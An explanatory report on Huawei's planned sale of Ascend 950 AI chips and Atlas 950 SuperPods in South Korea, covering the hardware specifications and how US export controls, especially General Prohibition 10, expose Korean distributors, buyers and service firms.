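# Huawei's Ascend SuperPods in South Korea: US export controls, alliance politics and the response of Korean buyers

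## What Huawei is offering in South Korea

Huawei is a Chinese manufacturer of telecommunications equipment, phones and computer chips, based in Shenzhen. Since December 2025, its South Korean subsidiary has talked publicly about selling Korean companies the Ascend 950, Huawei's newest family of AI chips. The largest product on offer is the Atlas 950 SuperPod, a computer that fills a row of cabinets and can contain a thousand or more of these chips. Huawei presents both as alternatives to products from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market.

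An AI accelerator is a chip designed for training and running AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Huawei calls its accelerators neural processing units (NPUs). Accelerators calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor in the same package. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's HBM. South Korea buys accelerators and is also the main source of the HBM they need.

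The biggest AI models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators spread them over many. Huawei's product for this is the SuperPod (the company writes "SuperPoD"). Huawei (2025) defined it as "a single logical machine" made up of several physical ones when it announced the Atlas 950. The chips sit in separate cabinets, but fast links let software treat them as one computer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In May 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to provide the company with items covered by the EAR. Since May 2025 BIS has also warned that using advanced Ascend chips anywhere in the world risks breaking the EAR, so Korean customers have to consider their own legal exposure too.

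### From a "second option" to a reported launch

Huawei Korea first set out its plan on 26 December 2025, at a press event in Seoul. According to Financial News' *Huawei Considers Launching AI Accelerators in Korea* (2025), Balian Wang, then its chief executive, said the company hoped to launch the Ascend 950 series in Korea in 2026 and would offer Korean firms "a second option beyond Nvidia". The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Launch AI Chip in Korea Next Year* (2025) reports a firmer statement from Wang, that Huawei planned to "officially launch" computing cards and data-centre products. Neither article gives a launch month, a price or a customer.

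Wang said Huawei would sell clusters of connected accelerators together with network equipment, storage and software. Since Huawei could integrate and service this package itself, he added, it might not need Korean partners for supply and sales. 남궁 (2025), in *화웨이코리아 “AI반도체 '어센드 950' 출시 기대*, reported that Huawei Korea was discussing Ascend 950 clusters with some unnamed Korean companies and planned to time the Korean launch to the start of global supply. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 2026 Ascend 950 Sales in South Korea* (2025) relayed Korean press reports of a launch in Malaysia in the same year as the Korean one.

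ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, published a much more detailed account on 1 July 2026. Citing industry sources, 정 (2026) reported in *화웨이 AI NPU 서버, 4분기 韓 상륙…엔비디아에 도전장* that Huawei Korea aimed to launch Ascend chips and the Atlas 950 SuperPod in the fourth quarter. The company had completed contracts with distributors and moved on to technical training and pricing, and it was considering a separate brand name for the Korean market. It looked likely to launch two models, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, at the same time.

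These details come from a newspaper report, not a company announcement. ETNews's sources supplied the fourth-quarter date, the distributors and the possible local brand, while the hope of selling in 2026 comes from Wang, on the record. Huawei Korea has since added little. *한국화웨이 총괄 "하모니OS 탑재 단말기 올해 1억대 돌파* (방, 2026) reports that when an audience member at a Seoul business breakfast on 24 November 2026 asked when Ascend would arrive, Huawei Korea's head, Winston Jiang, replied only that it was selling.

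The July account also differs from Wang's in two ways. Wang had ruled out selling chips individually, but ETNews reported that Huawei was offering single chips as well as the SuperPod. Wang had also suggested that Huawei might do without partners, but ETNews reported two master distributors, companies that bring a manufacturer's products into a country and supply resellers there. Huawei may have changed its mind, or it may intend to use distributors for smaller orders and integrate large systems itself, but the public statements do not show which.

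정 named one of the two distributors, SK Shieldus, a Korean guarding and cybersecurity company. Tom's Hardware's *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (2026) names the second as Hansol PNS, attributing this to the ETNews report. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 4Q26 Korea Launch of Ascend AI Chips* (2026), which summarizes the same report, mentions two distributors but also names only SK Shieldus. Hansol PNS's role is therefore less certain, though its past business with Huawei makes it an obvious candidate.

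Hansol PNS, an information technology company in the Hansol Group, signed a distribution agreement with Huawei Korea on 10 February 2023. It covered corporate storage and network equipment, according to 변 (2023) in *한솔PNS IT서비스부문, 한국화웨이와 총판 계약 체결*. Oh gives the same terms in *Korea Huawei Partners with Hansol PNS to Supply Enterprise Products*. At the signing, Kim Hyung-jun, who ran Hansol's IT services division, praised Huawei's ability to deliver good-value equipment reliably at a time of severe supply problems. Much the same argument now applies to accelerators. ETNews called SK Shieldus an existing partner and Tom's Hardware called it a longtime collaborator, but neither said which Huawei products it had handled. According to 정, Huawei picked the two firms for their technical knowledge and their experience in distributing its main products. Huawei also wants to bundle storage and network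 equipment with its accelerators, so a distributor that already sells that equipment has customers to approach.

### Two chips for two kinds of work

The Ascend 950PR and 950DT share a processor design and differ mainly in their memory. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) lists the specifications that Huawei announced in September 2025. Both chips were to perform a million billion operations a second (1 PFLOPS) with eight-bit numbers (FP8), and twice as many with four-bit numbers. The 950PR was to have 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, and the 950DT was to have 144 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second.

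Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, explained the split in a speech that Huawei published. He said that different stages of inference, the running of a finished model, need different amounts of computing power and memory. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes all the words in the user's prompt at once, so its speed depends on how fast the chip calculates, and slower memory is enough. Huawei aims the 950PR at this stage and at recommendation systems. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's stored values from memory again for each token. If a chip holds 80 gigabytes of these values, reading them all for each token takes 50 milliseconds at 1.6 terabytes a second and 20 milliseconds at 4 terabytes a second. Faster memory also helps in training, and Huawei sells the 950DT for both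 decode and training.

According to 정, the 950PR entered mass production in April 2026 and Huawei planned to release the 950DT in the fourth quarter. The 950DT's release date matters for Korea because the Atlas 950 SuperPod uses that chip.

Huawei brands the memory in the two chips as HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, and Korean coverage has treated it as proof that the company can manage without SK Hynix and Samsung. Tom's Hardware, however, reports that Huawei assembles the HBM itself but uses dies, the individual pieces of silicon in the stack, from foreign sources. 남궁 likewise credited Huawei with self-reliance at the package level, which is a narrower achievement than making every layer inside the package.

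### Why Huawei sells clusters

A single Ascend chip is weaker than its American rivals, and Huawei does not dispute this. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that one Ascend chip delivers about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, but does not specify the Ascend model. Xu conceded to the same outlet that the single chip lags behind Nvidia's and that the surrounding software also differs, but said he was confident in the product once the chips are joined into SuperPods and clusters. The chips are weaker because US controls keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. Huawei says it aims to meet demand with the production processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland", and it can compensate for slower chips by connecting more of them.

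Adding chips helps only if they do not spend their time waiting for data from each other. When a model is too large for one accelerator, each chip holds part of it and has to exchange intermediate results with the others many times for every token. Ordinary clusters send these results over a general-purpose network, and a larger share of the hardware sits idle as the cluster grows. Huawei instead connects its chips with its own link, UnifiedBus (Lingqu in Chinese). Xu promised 2 terabytes a second for each Ascend 950, two and a half times as much as for the previous model, the 910C. UnifiedBus also lets a chip read and write another chip's memory directly by its address, without first packing the data into a message. Huawei puts the round-trip delay at three microseconds. The links between cabinets are optical because copper cable loses speed over distance.

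The drawbacks of this approach are the electricity and space it requires. According to Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 SuperPod, one cabinet of 64 chips uses about 100 kilowatts and weighs 1.7 tonnes.

권 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인]통신 장비 진입 전략과 유사…화웨이 AI 칩 '가격' 앞세워 빈틈 공략*, compares Huawei's plan to sell whole systems with its entry into the Korean telecoms market around 2013, when operators were racing to build fourth-generation (LTE) networks. Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung led the equipment market. Huawei offered complete systems at lower prices, and LG Uplus, one of the three national operators, bought them despite security concerns. In 2026 Korean companies are racing to get accelerators, in a market where Nvidia holds 80 to 90 per cent and its products are expensive and hard to get. Huawei is again expected to compete on price. But a customer who buys accelerators, servers and network from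 one manufacturer depends on it for repairs, software and every later extension, and 권 warns of this lock-in. A proprietary link such as UnifiedBus would increase the dependence, because the customer could not simply add another company's accelerators to the same SuperPod.

### 8,192 chips or 1,024

Reports about Korea describe the Atlas 950 SuperPod as a system of up to 8,192 chips. Huawei announced that figure in September 2025 and repeated it on 1 March 2026, in a release that AAP carried as *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing* (2026). Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* describes the system as having 128 cabinets for computing and 32 for communication, which take up about 1,000 square metres.

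The system that Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026 was an eighth of that size. Ahead of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which opened on 17 July, the company advertised a SuperPod of 1,024 chips with 1 EFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS) at FP8 and called it the largest in the industry. The product page offers only two configurations, with 64 or 1,024 chips. Two months later Huawei presented the next generation, the Atlas 960, and Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reported that it raised the maximum from 1,024 chips to 4,096. This implies that no Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips was on sale. The Atlas 960 is also smaller than the 15,488-chip system that Huawei promised in 2025.

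The table compares the announced design with the listed product. The larger system's performance and link speed come from Converge Digest. The smaller system's cabinet count and both memory totals are calculated from the other figures.

| | Design announced in September 2025 | System on Huawei's product page |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT chips | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Computing cabinets | 128 | 16 |
| Performance at FP8 | 8 EFLOPS | up to 1 EFLOPS |
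| Total link bandwidth | 16 petabytes a second | 1.72 petabytes a second |
| HBM per chip | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| HBM in the whole system | about 1,180 TB | about 98 TB |

Each chip also has a third less HBM than Huawei announced. A cabinet of 64 chips delivers 58.8 PFLOPS at FP8, or about 0.92 PFLOPS per chip. Sixteen cabinets would therefore deliver 0.94 EFLOPS, which Huawei rounds up to 1, and draw around 1.6 megawatts.

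Huawei gives no reason for the smaller maximum in these documents. The figure for a Korean buyer to plan with is 1,024 chips, and the 8,192 in the ETNews report most likely repeats the original announcement. A customer could still connect eight SuperPods to get 8,192 chips, but by Huawei's definitions that would be a cluster of eight machines, without the single shared memory that distinguishes a SuperPod.

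Huawei advertises "256 TB unified global memory addressing" for the SuperPod, but its 1,024 chips have 96 gigabytes of HBM each, or about 98 terabytes in total. The advertised figure describes an address space, the range of memory locations that the chips can refer to, which may cover several kinds of memory and may exceed what is installed. It may include DDR5, the ordinary memory of servers. Each cabinet has up to 192 slots for 64-gigabyte DDR5 modules, so sixteen full cabinets would add about 197 terabytes and take the total past 256. The figure could also come from the addressing scheme, since a 48-bit address, a common width in server processors, can reach exactly 256 terabytes in binary units.

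The HBM on the 64 chips in one cabinet can deliver 256 terabytes a second in total, while the cabinet's DDR5 could deliver about 10 if every slot had its own channel to the processor. Data used for every token therefore belongs in HBM, and DDR5 suits data used less often, such as the stored context of earlier conversations. The 98 terabytes is the place to start when working out which models will run at full speed.

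Few Korean companies would need a full SuperPod, and Huawei also offers smaller systems. *슈퍼팟 1천세트 깔았다…화웨이 ‘AI 풀스택’의 힘* (박, 2026) reports that Huawei displayed the Atlas 850E at the AI Festa trade fair in Seoul in October 2026. Customers can combine these servers into SuperPods of 32 to 1,024 chips. Forrester described the closely related Atlas 850 as an air-cooled machine with eight chips, which would suit data centres without the liquid cooling that the Atlas 950 uses. Huawei's representative at the stand said that more than 1,000 SuperPods of all series were in commercial use, citing Chinese hospitals as an example.

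Korean buyers might also be able to rent Ascend computing power. Huawei's cloud division opened its Ascend 950 computing service to customers outside China on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Customers of such a service use the chips over the internet without installing anything. The report does not list the countries where the service is available or mention South Korea.

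## Why US export law reaches a Huawei chip used in South Korea

BIS claims authority over a Chinese supplier's sale of an Atlas 950 SuperPod to a Korean company, even if no American company takes part and nothing crosses the US border. Its argument has three steps. First, the chip was made with American software or factory equipment, so it falls under the EAR, and producing it for Huawei required a US licence. Second, Huawei and its manufacturer probably had no such licence. Third, the EAR forbid anyone who knows of a violation, in any country, to deal in the goods afterwards. Each step depends on the one before, so the argument fails if a buyer can disprove the first.

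### American tools in a Chinese factory

The foreign direct product rule extends the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to certain goods made outside the United States. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under the EAR if its makers used specified technology or software, such as a US program for laying out circuits. It can also fall under the EAR if they made it in a plant, or with a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the product of such technology.

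The second route is broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The equipment can be made in the United States or abroad, so a Dutch or Japanese machine can bring a chip under the EAR if the machine is a direct product of the specified US technology. One such machine is enough, even if Chinese companies built all the others.

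Whether an item under the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who is involved. Two versions of the rule matter for Huawei. The advanced computing version covers powerful chips, which BIS defines under control number 3A090, and the computers that contain them. The Entity List version covers transactions with organisations that carry a special footnote on that list. BIS designed it for Huawei and later used it against other Chinese organisations, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. This version applies to any item made by either route, whatever its performance, so Huawei could not avoid the EAR just by selling a slower chip.

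South Korea's alliance with the US offers little protection. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* includes South Korea in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which BIS treats more favourably than most. In December 2024 the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule mainly covered goods bound for countries of concern, or for companies with headquarters in China or Macau. It now applies to goods bound for any country, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote other parts of the EAR in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The alleged violations also happened before any chip left for Korea, when Huawei and its manufacturer were passing designs and chips to each other inside China.

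Korean chipmakers are already subject to US controls on goods they make in South Korea. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC had told Chinese customers they would hold back some advanced chips until the US government licensed the shipments. The report named the search company Baidu's chip unit and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as Samsung customers. Samsung needs permission because it manufactures with US technology. BIS applies the same reasoning to the factories that make chips for Huawei.

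### The presumption that nobody had a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the second step on 13 May 2025 in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*. The guidance identified three points in the making of an advanced Chinese chip where the law had probably required a licence: when the designer sent its design files to the factory, when the factory sent the finished chips back to the designer or on to a seller, and when an organisation with one of the special Entity List footnotes took part in a transaction at any stage of development or production.

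BIS then reasoned that Chinese companies had "likely" designed these chips with US software or technology, manufactured them on equipment derived from it, or both, so there was a "high probability" that the companies needed a licence. Unless they had obtained one, making the chips probably broke the EAR. The document applies this presumption to a whole class of products, without naming a factory or describing an investigation of a particular chip.

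The guidance gives Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. BIS said the list was not exhaustive and would be updated as needed. The presumption covers every chip that meets the parameters of 3A090 and comes from a company that is based, or has a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The warning also covers boards, servers and assemblies, so it applies whether a Korean customer buys single chips or a complete SuperPod.

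As its one exception, BIS will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, for instance through destructive testing. The exception refers to the capabilities of "an individual IC" (integrated circuit). A Korean company could not safely rely on this exception if it ran its own AI models on a borrowed Ascend server to see whether the product suited its business.

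### How General Prohibition 10 reaches the buyer

The first two steps concern Huawei and its suppliers. General Prohibition 10 (GP10) applies to everyone who deals with the chip later. GP10, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, forbids a person to sell, transfer, finance, order, buy, store, use, loan, transport or "otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. A distributor, a buyer, a bank and a maintenance company could therefore each break the rule over the same SuperPod.

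The EAR's licence exceptions, which allow certain exports without an application, do not apply to GP10. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that a company would need a separate waiver. The law firm reads the guidance as effectively prohibiting both US and non-US persons from using or dealing in the three named chips and comparable ones.

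Whether a buyer violates the EAR then depends on its "knowledge", which has a wider meaning in the regulations than in ordinary speech. Peter Lichtenbaum, a Covington & Burling lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that it includes awareness of a high probability that a violation exists or will occur. The regulatory definition also allows BIS to infer such awareness when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts, so a buyer doesn't protect itself by choosing not to ask Huawei where the chip came from.

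The guidance uses the same words, "high probability", for the missing licence. Before May 2025, a Korean company could have said that it knew nothing about how Huawei produced its chips, but a company that has read the guidance knows that BIS considers a violation highly probable. Lichtenbaum concludes that BIS has effectively ensured that the knowledge element is satisfied, and that a company dealing in such a chip may be liable unless it can show that BIS authorized the chip's production.

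Before 2022, GP10 mostly came up when a company discovered and reported its own illegal export, and then needed a waiver before it could touch the goods again. After Russia invaded Ukraine that year, BIS used GP10 to put a whole industry on notice. It published a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of the EAR, and warned that anyone anywhere who serviced them risked punishment. The list grew to hundreds of aircraft. Freshfields, another law firm, compares the chip guidance to an industry-wide version of an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that a particular transaction needs a licence.

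### The Ascend 950 against the 3A090 threshold

The guidance does not mention the Ascend 950, which Huawei announced four months later. Whether the presumption covers that chip depends on the parameters of 3A090, an entry in the US list of controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the entry in October 2022, and Nvidia then designed chips for China that stayed outside its limits. BIS tightened those limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

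The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip usually performs about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by length stops a manufacturer from escaping the control by quoting performance in a different number format. A TPP of 4,800 is enough to bring a chip under 3A090.

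Huawei announced 1,000 trillion operations a second for the 950 with eight-bit numbers:

1,000 × 8 = 8,000

The four-bit figure gives the same result, since 2,000 × 4 is also 8,000. At the slightly lower speed on Huawei's product page, the TPP is about 7,350. Both variants of the 950 are therefore well above the threshold on Huawei's own figures, and their different memory does not affect the calculation.

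The 4,800 threshold still appears to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended the chip controls on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule's summary lists new licence requirements for data centres and for five countries, and tighter conditions for chip factories, but no change to the performance limits in 3A090. To exclude the 950, BIS would have to raise the threshold by more than half.

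BIS does not appear to have added the 950 to its list of examples by early December 2026. This helps a buyer only a little, because the presumption covers all Chinese chips that meet the 3A090 parameters, and BIS said the models it named were only examples. A buyer could still argue that BIS has never made a claim about how Huawei makes the 950, which matters if Huawei makes it differently from the older models.

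### What happened to the guidance after May 2025

In its first press release on the guidance, BIS stated that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It quickly revised the release, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records that BIS had published the updated version by 16 May. In the guidance itself, BIS warns that using the chips "risks" a violation, and this is the wording that counts. Under it, a Korean company that runs an Ascend chip has not automatically broken US law, but it has taken a risk, because BIS thinks a violation is likely and has warned that it may act.

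Three later BIS documents on AI chips are easy to confuse with the GP10 guidance. They mainly concern Chinese access to advanced chips, whereas the GP10 guidance concerns other people's use of Chinese chips. In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review of licence applications for some advanced chips going to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes the guidance BIS issued on 31 May 2026 on exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips when a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

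The November rule does not appear to turn the guidance into regulation. It amends ten parts of the EAR, but not Part 736, which contains GP10, and its summary does not mention Huawei or a presumption about Chinese-made chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) lists nothing newer than this rule. In May 2026 TIMEWELL, a Japanese vendor of export-compliance software, still treated the guidance as current, while noting that it was "not a new statute" and that its interpretation remained open to legal debate. On this evidence, BIS has not withdrawn the guidance, changed its text since May 2025 or written it into the EAR.

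### Guidance without a regulation behind it

BIS says its guidance created no new prohibition and only tells companies how it sees the facts. GP10 is a regulation, in a section of the EAR that dates from 1996, and the foreign direct product rule and the definition of knowledge are regulations too. Critics can object that an agency cannot create a prohibition by posting a document on its website, but BIS's answer is sound as far as it goes. If a Korean buyer knew for certain that a chip's production had broken the EAR, GP10 would apply to the purchase even if BIS had never issued any guidance.

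The presumption against Chinese chips is harder to defend on this ground because BIS has set presumptions by regulation elsewhere. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a rule BIS issued in January 2025, requires companies that manufacture and package chips to presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090, and the EAR set out how they can overcome that presumption. BIS invited public comments on the rule, and it issued another in November 2026 to narrow the ways of overcoming the presumption. The presumption against Chinese chips went through no such process. The guidance offers a buyer one way to deal with it, by confirming with the supplier that BIS authorized the chip's production.

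A decision by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives this objection some support. In May 2025 BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration. On 12 May 2026 the GAO found that this announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the non-enforcement policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. A company facing a penalty could argue that the GP10 guidance, issued the same day as the press release, is also an unsubmitted rule. But the GAO's decision concerned only the press release, and Holland & Knight expects it to have little practical effect because the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce particular requirements.

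The scope of the guidance is also disputed. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials, answering questions from industry groups in meetings, read GP10 very broadly. They said it would apply to a company supplying any item that a third party will build into a server with a covered Chinese chip. They also counted software updates as servicing the chip if the software supports its use. Lichtenbaum calls the legal basis for this unclear. GP10 concerns dealings with the item involved in the violation, and a company that sells a power supply or a network card for such a server arguably neither uses nor services the chip. Lichtenbaum urged BIS to publish its interpretation and reasoning in an official document. The dispute makes little difference to buyers, since "buy" and "use" are both in the text of GP10, but it matters much more to Korean companies that might supply parts or software for someone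 else's Ascend system.

### Facts that a buyer cannot see

The presumption depends on what happened inside a Chinese factory, and Huawei reveals very little about that. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM* noted that Huawei had not disclosed which foundry (contract chip factory) makes the 950, how it packages the chip or how it produces the memory. A Korean customer cannot tell from a finished accelerator which software laid out its circuits or which machine etched them.

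BIS says that before doing anything GP10 mentions, a company should confirm with its supplier that BIS authorized both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the transfer of the chip from the factory to its designer or seller. The EAR also include a model certificate, which CustomsMobile reproduces, for an authorized official of the supplier to sign, stating to the best of their knowledge whether an item falls under the foreign direct product rule.

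The guidance sends a buyer of Ascend chips to the supplier, Huawei, whose own conduct is in question. The buyer cannot check a claim by Huawei that it needed no licence because it used no American technology, and if Huawei says nothing, the presumption stands. BIS knows which licences it has granted, so it could itself tell the buyer whether Huawei had received one.

The evidence is also much weaker for Huawei's chips than for the Russian aircraft. BIS listed individual aircraft, and others can observe a flight to Moscow. For the chips, BIS infers a violation from the industry's general dependence on American tools. That inference may well be correct, but it applies to a class of products rather than to any individual chip.

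GP10 requires knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur". At a hearing, a defendant could argue that BIS must first prove a real violation, because nobody can know of one that never happened. BIS could reply that, under its definition of knowledge, awareness of a high probability is enough. The defendant seems to have the better reading, because the definition describes a state of mind and does not remove the need for a violation to know about. But the defendant could make this argument only after BIS had opened a case, and a company deciding whether to buy a SuperPod would probably prefer to avoid one.

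### American rules on Korean soil

The guidance addresses companies "in the United States and abroad", and the objection to its reach abroad is the most political one. States normally regulate what happens on their own territory and what their own citizens and companies do. A Korean company using a Chinese computer in Seoul is neither American nor operating on US territory. China protested soon after the guidance appeared. Freshfields reports that China called the measures discriminatory and invoked its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, warning that those who help carry them out could face legal consequences in China.

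The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its claim on the item, not the person. If American technology helped to make a chip, the EAR apply to that chip even after it changes hands. The wording of the regulations supports this reading. General Prohibition 7, which covers support for weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, restricts "U.S. persons", while General Prohibition 10 (GP10) has no such limit and addresses "you". A separate BIS section on goods that may have reached Libya illegally, *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, restates GP10 and says that it binds everyone, "including a non-U.S. Third Party". Freshfields at one point describes GP10 as a restriction on US persons, but its summary says the guidance also warns non-US companies, which fits the text better.

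Although the US regulations cover a Huawei chip used in South Korea, a Korean court would not be bound by BIS's view of its own authority. In practice BIS can enforce the regulations without a Korean court, because its penalties include cutting a company off from American goods. A Korean company large enough to want a SuperPod probably depends on those goods.

### Would a more Chinese chip escape?

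The foreign direct product rule applies only where there is an American input. If Huawei designed a chip without the specified American software or technology, and its manufacturer used no equipment derived from them, neither the advanced computing version nor the Entity List version would apply. GP10 would not apply either, unless the chip contained controlled American parts, which can bring a foreign product under the EAR by another route. Whether a chip has an American input is a more pressing question for the 950, because Huawei makes it with more Chinese technology than the chips that BIS named.

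Huawei's older chips had obviously foreign parts. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. It estimates that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both in 2024 and 2025. In a chip like that, BIS can point to foreign parts that Huawei should not have been able to obtain without a licence.

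Epoch AI expects Huawei to rely much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, for the 950. It says the 950's processor dies are made with SMIC's N+3 process, the third generation of its 7-nanometre technology. Each die is about 400 square millimetres, down from 665 in the 910C. Huawei probably made the dies smaller because SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

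Physical evidence about N+3 comes from a different Huawei product, the Kirin 9030 phone chip. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) found that SMIC achieves the density of TSMC's N6 process with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method of printing circuits, which requires several passes for the finest layers. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also identifies the process as N+3. These studies show that SMIC can make advanced chips without the newest lithography machines. However, a finished chip does not reveal who built the machines that made it, so the studies cannot show that SMIC manages without American equipment, or without foreign equipment that depends on American technology.

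The presumption that American technology was used to design or make the 950's processor remains reasonable, though no public evidence proves it. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030. Lithography is also just one stage of production, and a single essential American machine at another stage, even a tester, would meet BIS's definition. Even if every machine in the factory were Chinese, the presumption would still apply if the chip was designed with American software.

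The memory adds a second difficulty, which differs between the two variants. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses a slower type of memory, similar to that in phones and laptops and possibly supplied by the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. It bases this partly on a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The 950DT, the variant in the SuperPod, needs HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese suppliers can provide enough HBM for about 240,000 of these chips in 2026, and that Huawei will make another 80,000 that year with smuggled HBM.

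Epoch AI estimates that about one 950DT in four contains smuggled memory, though it says its whole production mix is uncertain. BIS has controlled certain HBM since December 2024, so smuggling it to Huawei would probably be a violation regardless of which tools SMIC used to make the processor. GP10 covers dealings with an item "in whole or in part", so BIS could argue that it applies to a complete accelerator containing such memory. A customer could not tell which memory a particular SuperPod contained. The Chinese memory would also be subject to the EAR unless its manufacturer had avoided American technology.

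Huawei's next chips are unlikely to change this much. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the processor dies for the Ascend 960 on N+3 as well. It expects SMIC to make those for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, on a successor process that also relies on DUV lithography.

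## What distributors, buyers and cloud customers risk

BIS would have a much stronger case under GP10 against some companies that deal with Ascend chips than against others, depending on which of the forbidden actions they take and what they know about the chips. The table sorts the people involved in a typical sale, on the assumption that BIS can establish a violation in the chip's production. A defendant could dispute that assumption, as explained above.

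| Role | Words of GP10 that fit | BIS's case |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor | order, buy, store, sell, transport | Strong |
| Data centre operator | order, buy, use | Strong |
| Leasing company | buy, finance, loan | Strong |
| Bank | finance | Strong for a loan to buy the chips, weak for a general loan |
| Maintenance engineer | service | Strong for repairs, disputed for software |
| Customer renting Ascend servers from a cloud | use | Arguable |
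| Customer of an AI model that a cloud runs on Ascend | use | Weak |
| End user of an application | use, at most | Very weak |

### The companies that handle the hardware

A distributor has the weakest defence. It buys directly from Huawei, so it is well placed to ask about licences and could hardly claim not to know of the guidance. It is also exposed before any chip arrives. Lichtenbaum points out that a companion provision of the EAR forbids "negotiations to facilitate" the activities in GP10. Negotiating the price of a particular order would fit that description. It is less clear whether the provision covers a general distribution agreement, like the ones ETNews reported, because such an agreement may not yet concern any particular chips.

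A data centre operator is at risk for as long as it runs the machine. Hughes Hubbard (2025), an American law firm, concluded that data centre companies seeking to comply would have to stop using such chips until the supplier confirmed that BIS had authorized them, or until they obtained authorization themselves. Crowell & Moring describes any further activity with an unauthorized chip as "an ongoing violation". It accepts that a company can overcome BIS's presumption, but expects this to be difficult. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also treats the operator as exposed but is less definite about whether it would be violating the rules, saying in one place that the guidance effectively requires a licence for any use and in another that dealings "may potentially" violate the EAR.

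A bank's risk depends on what it knows about how the loan is used. A bank that lends specifically for a SuperPod finances the purchase and will have seen the contract, but one that gives the operator a general credit line may never learn what the money bought. Hughes Hubbard notes that BIS had already warned financial institutions about GP10 in October 2024. A leasing company is more exposed than a bank because it buys the machine, owns it and hands it to the customer.

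An engineer who replaces a failed Ascend board is servicing the chip or the server that contains it. A ban on servicing can be effective. In a warning that Lichtenbaum quotes, BIS said that cutting off every form of service left aircraft in Russia "effectively grounded" for international flights. A SuperPod also needs spare parts, cooling maintenance and software updates. If Korean maintenance companies refused this work, the SuperPod's owner would depend on Huawei's own staff.

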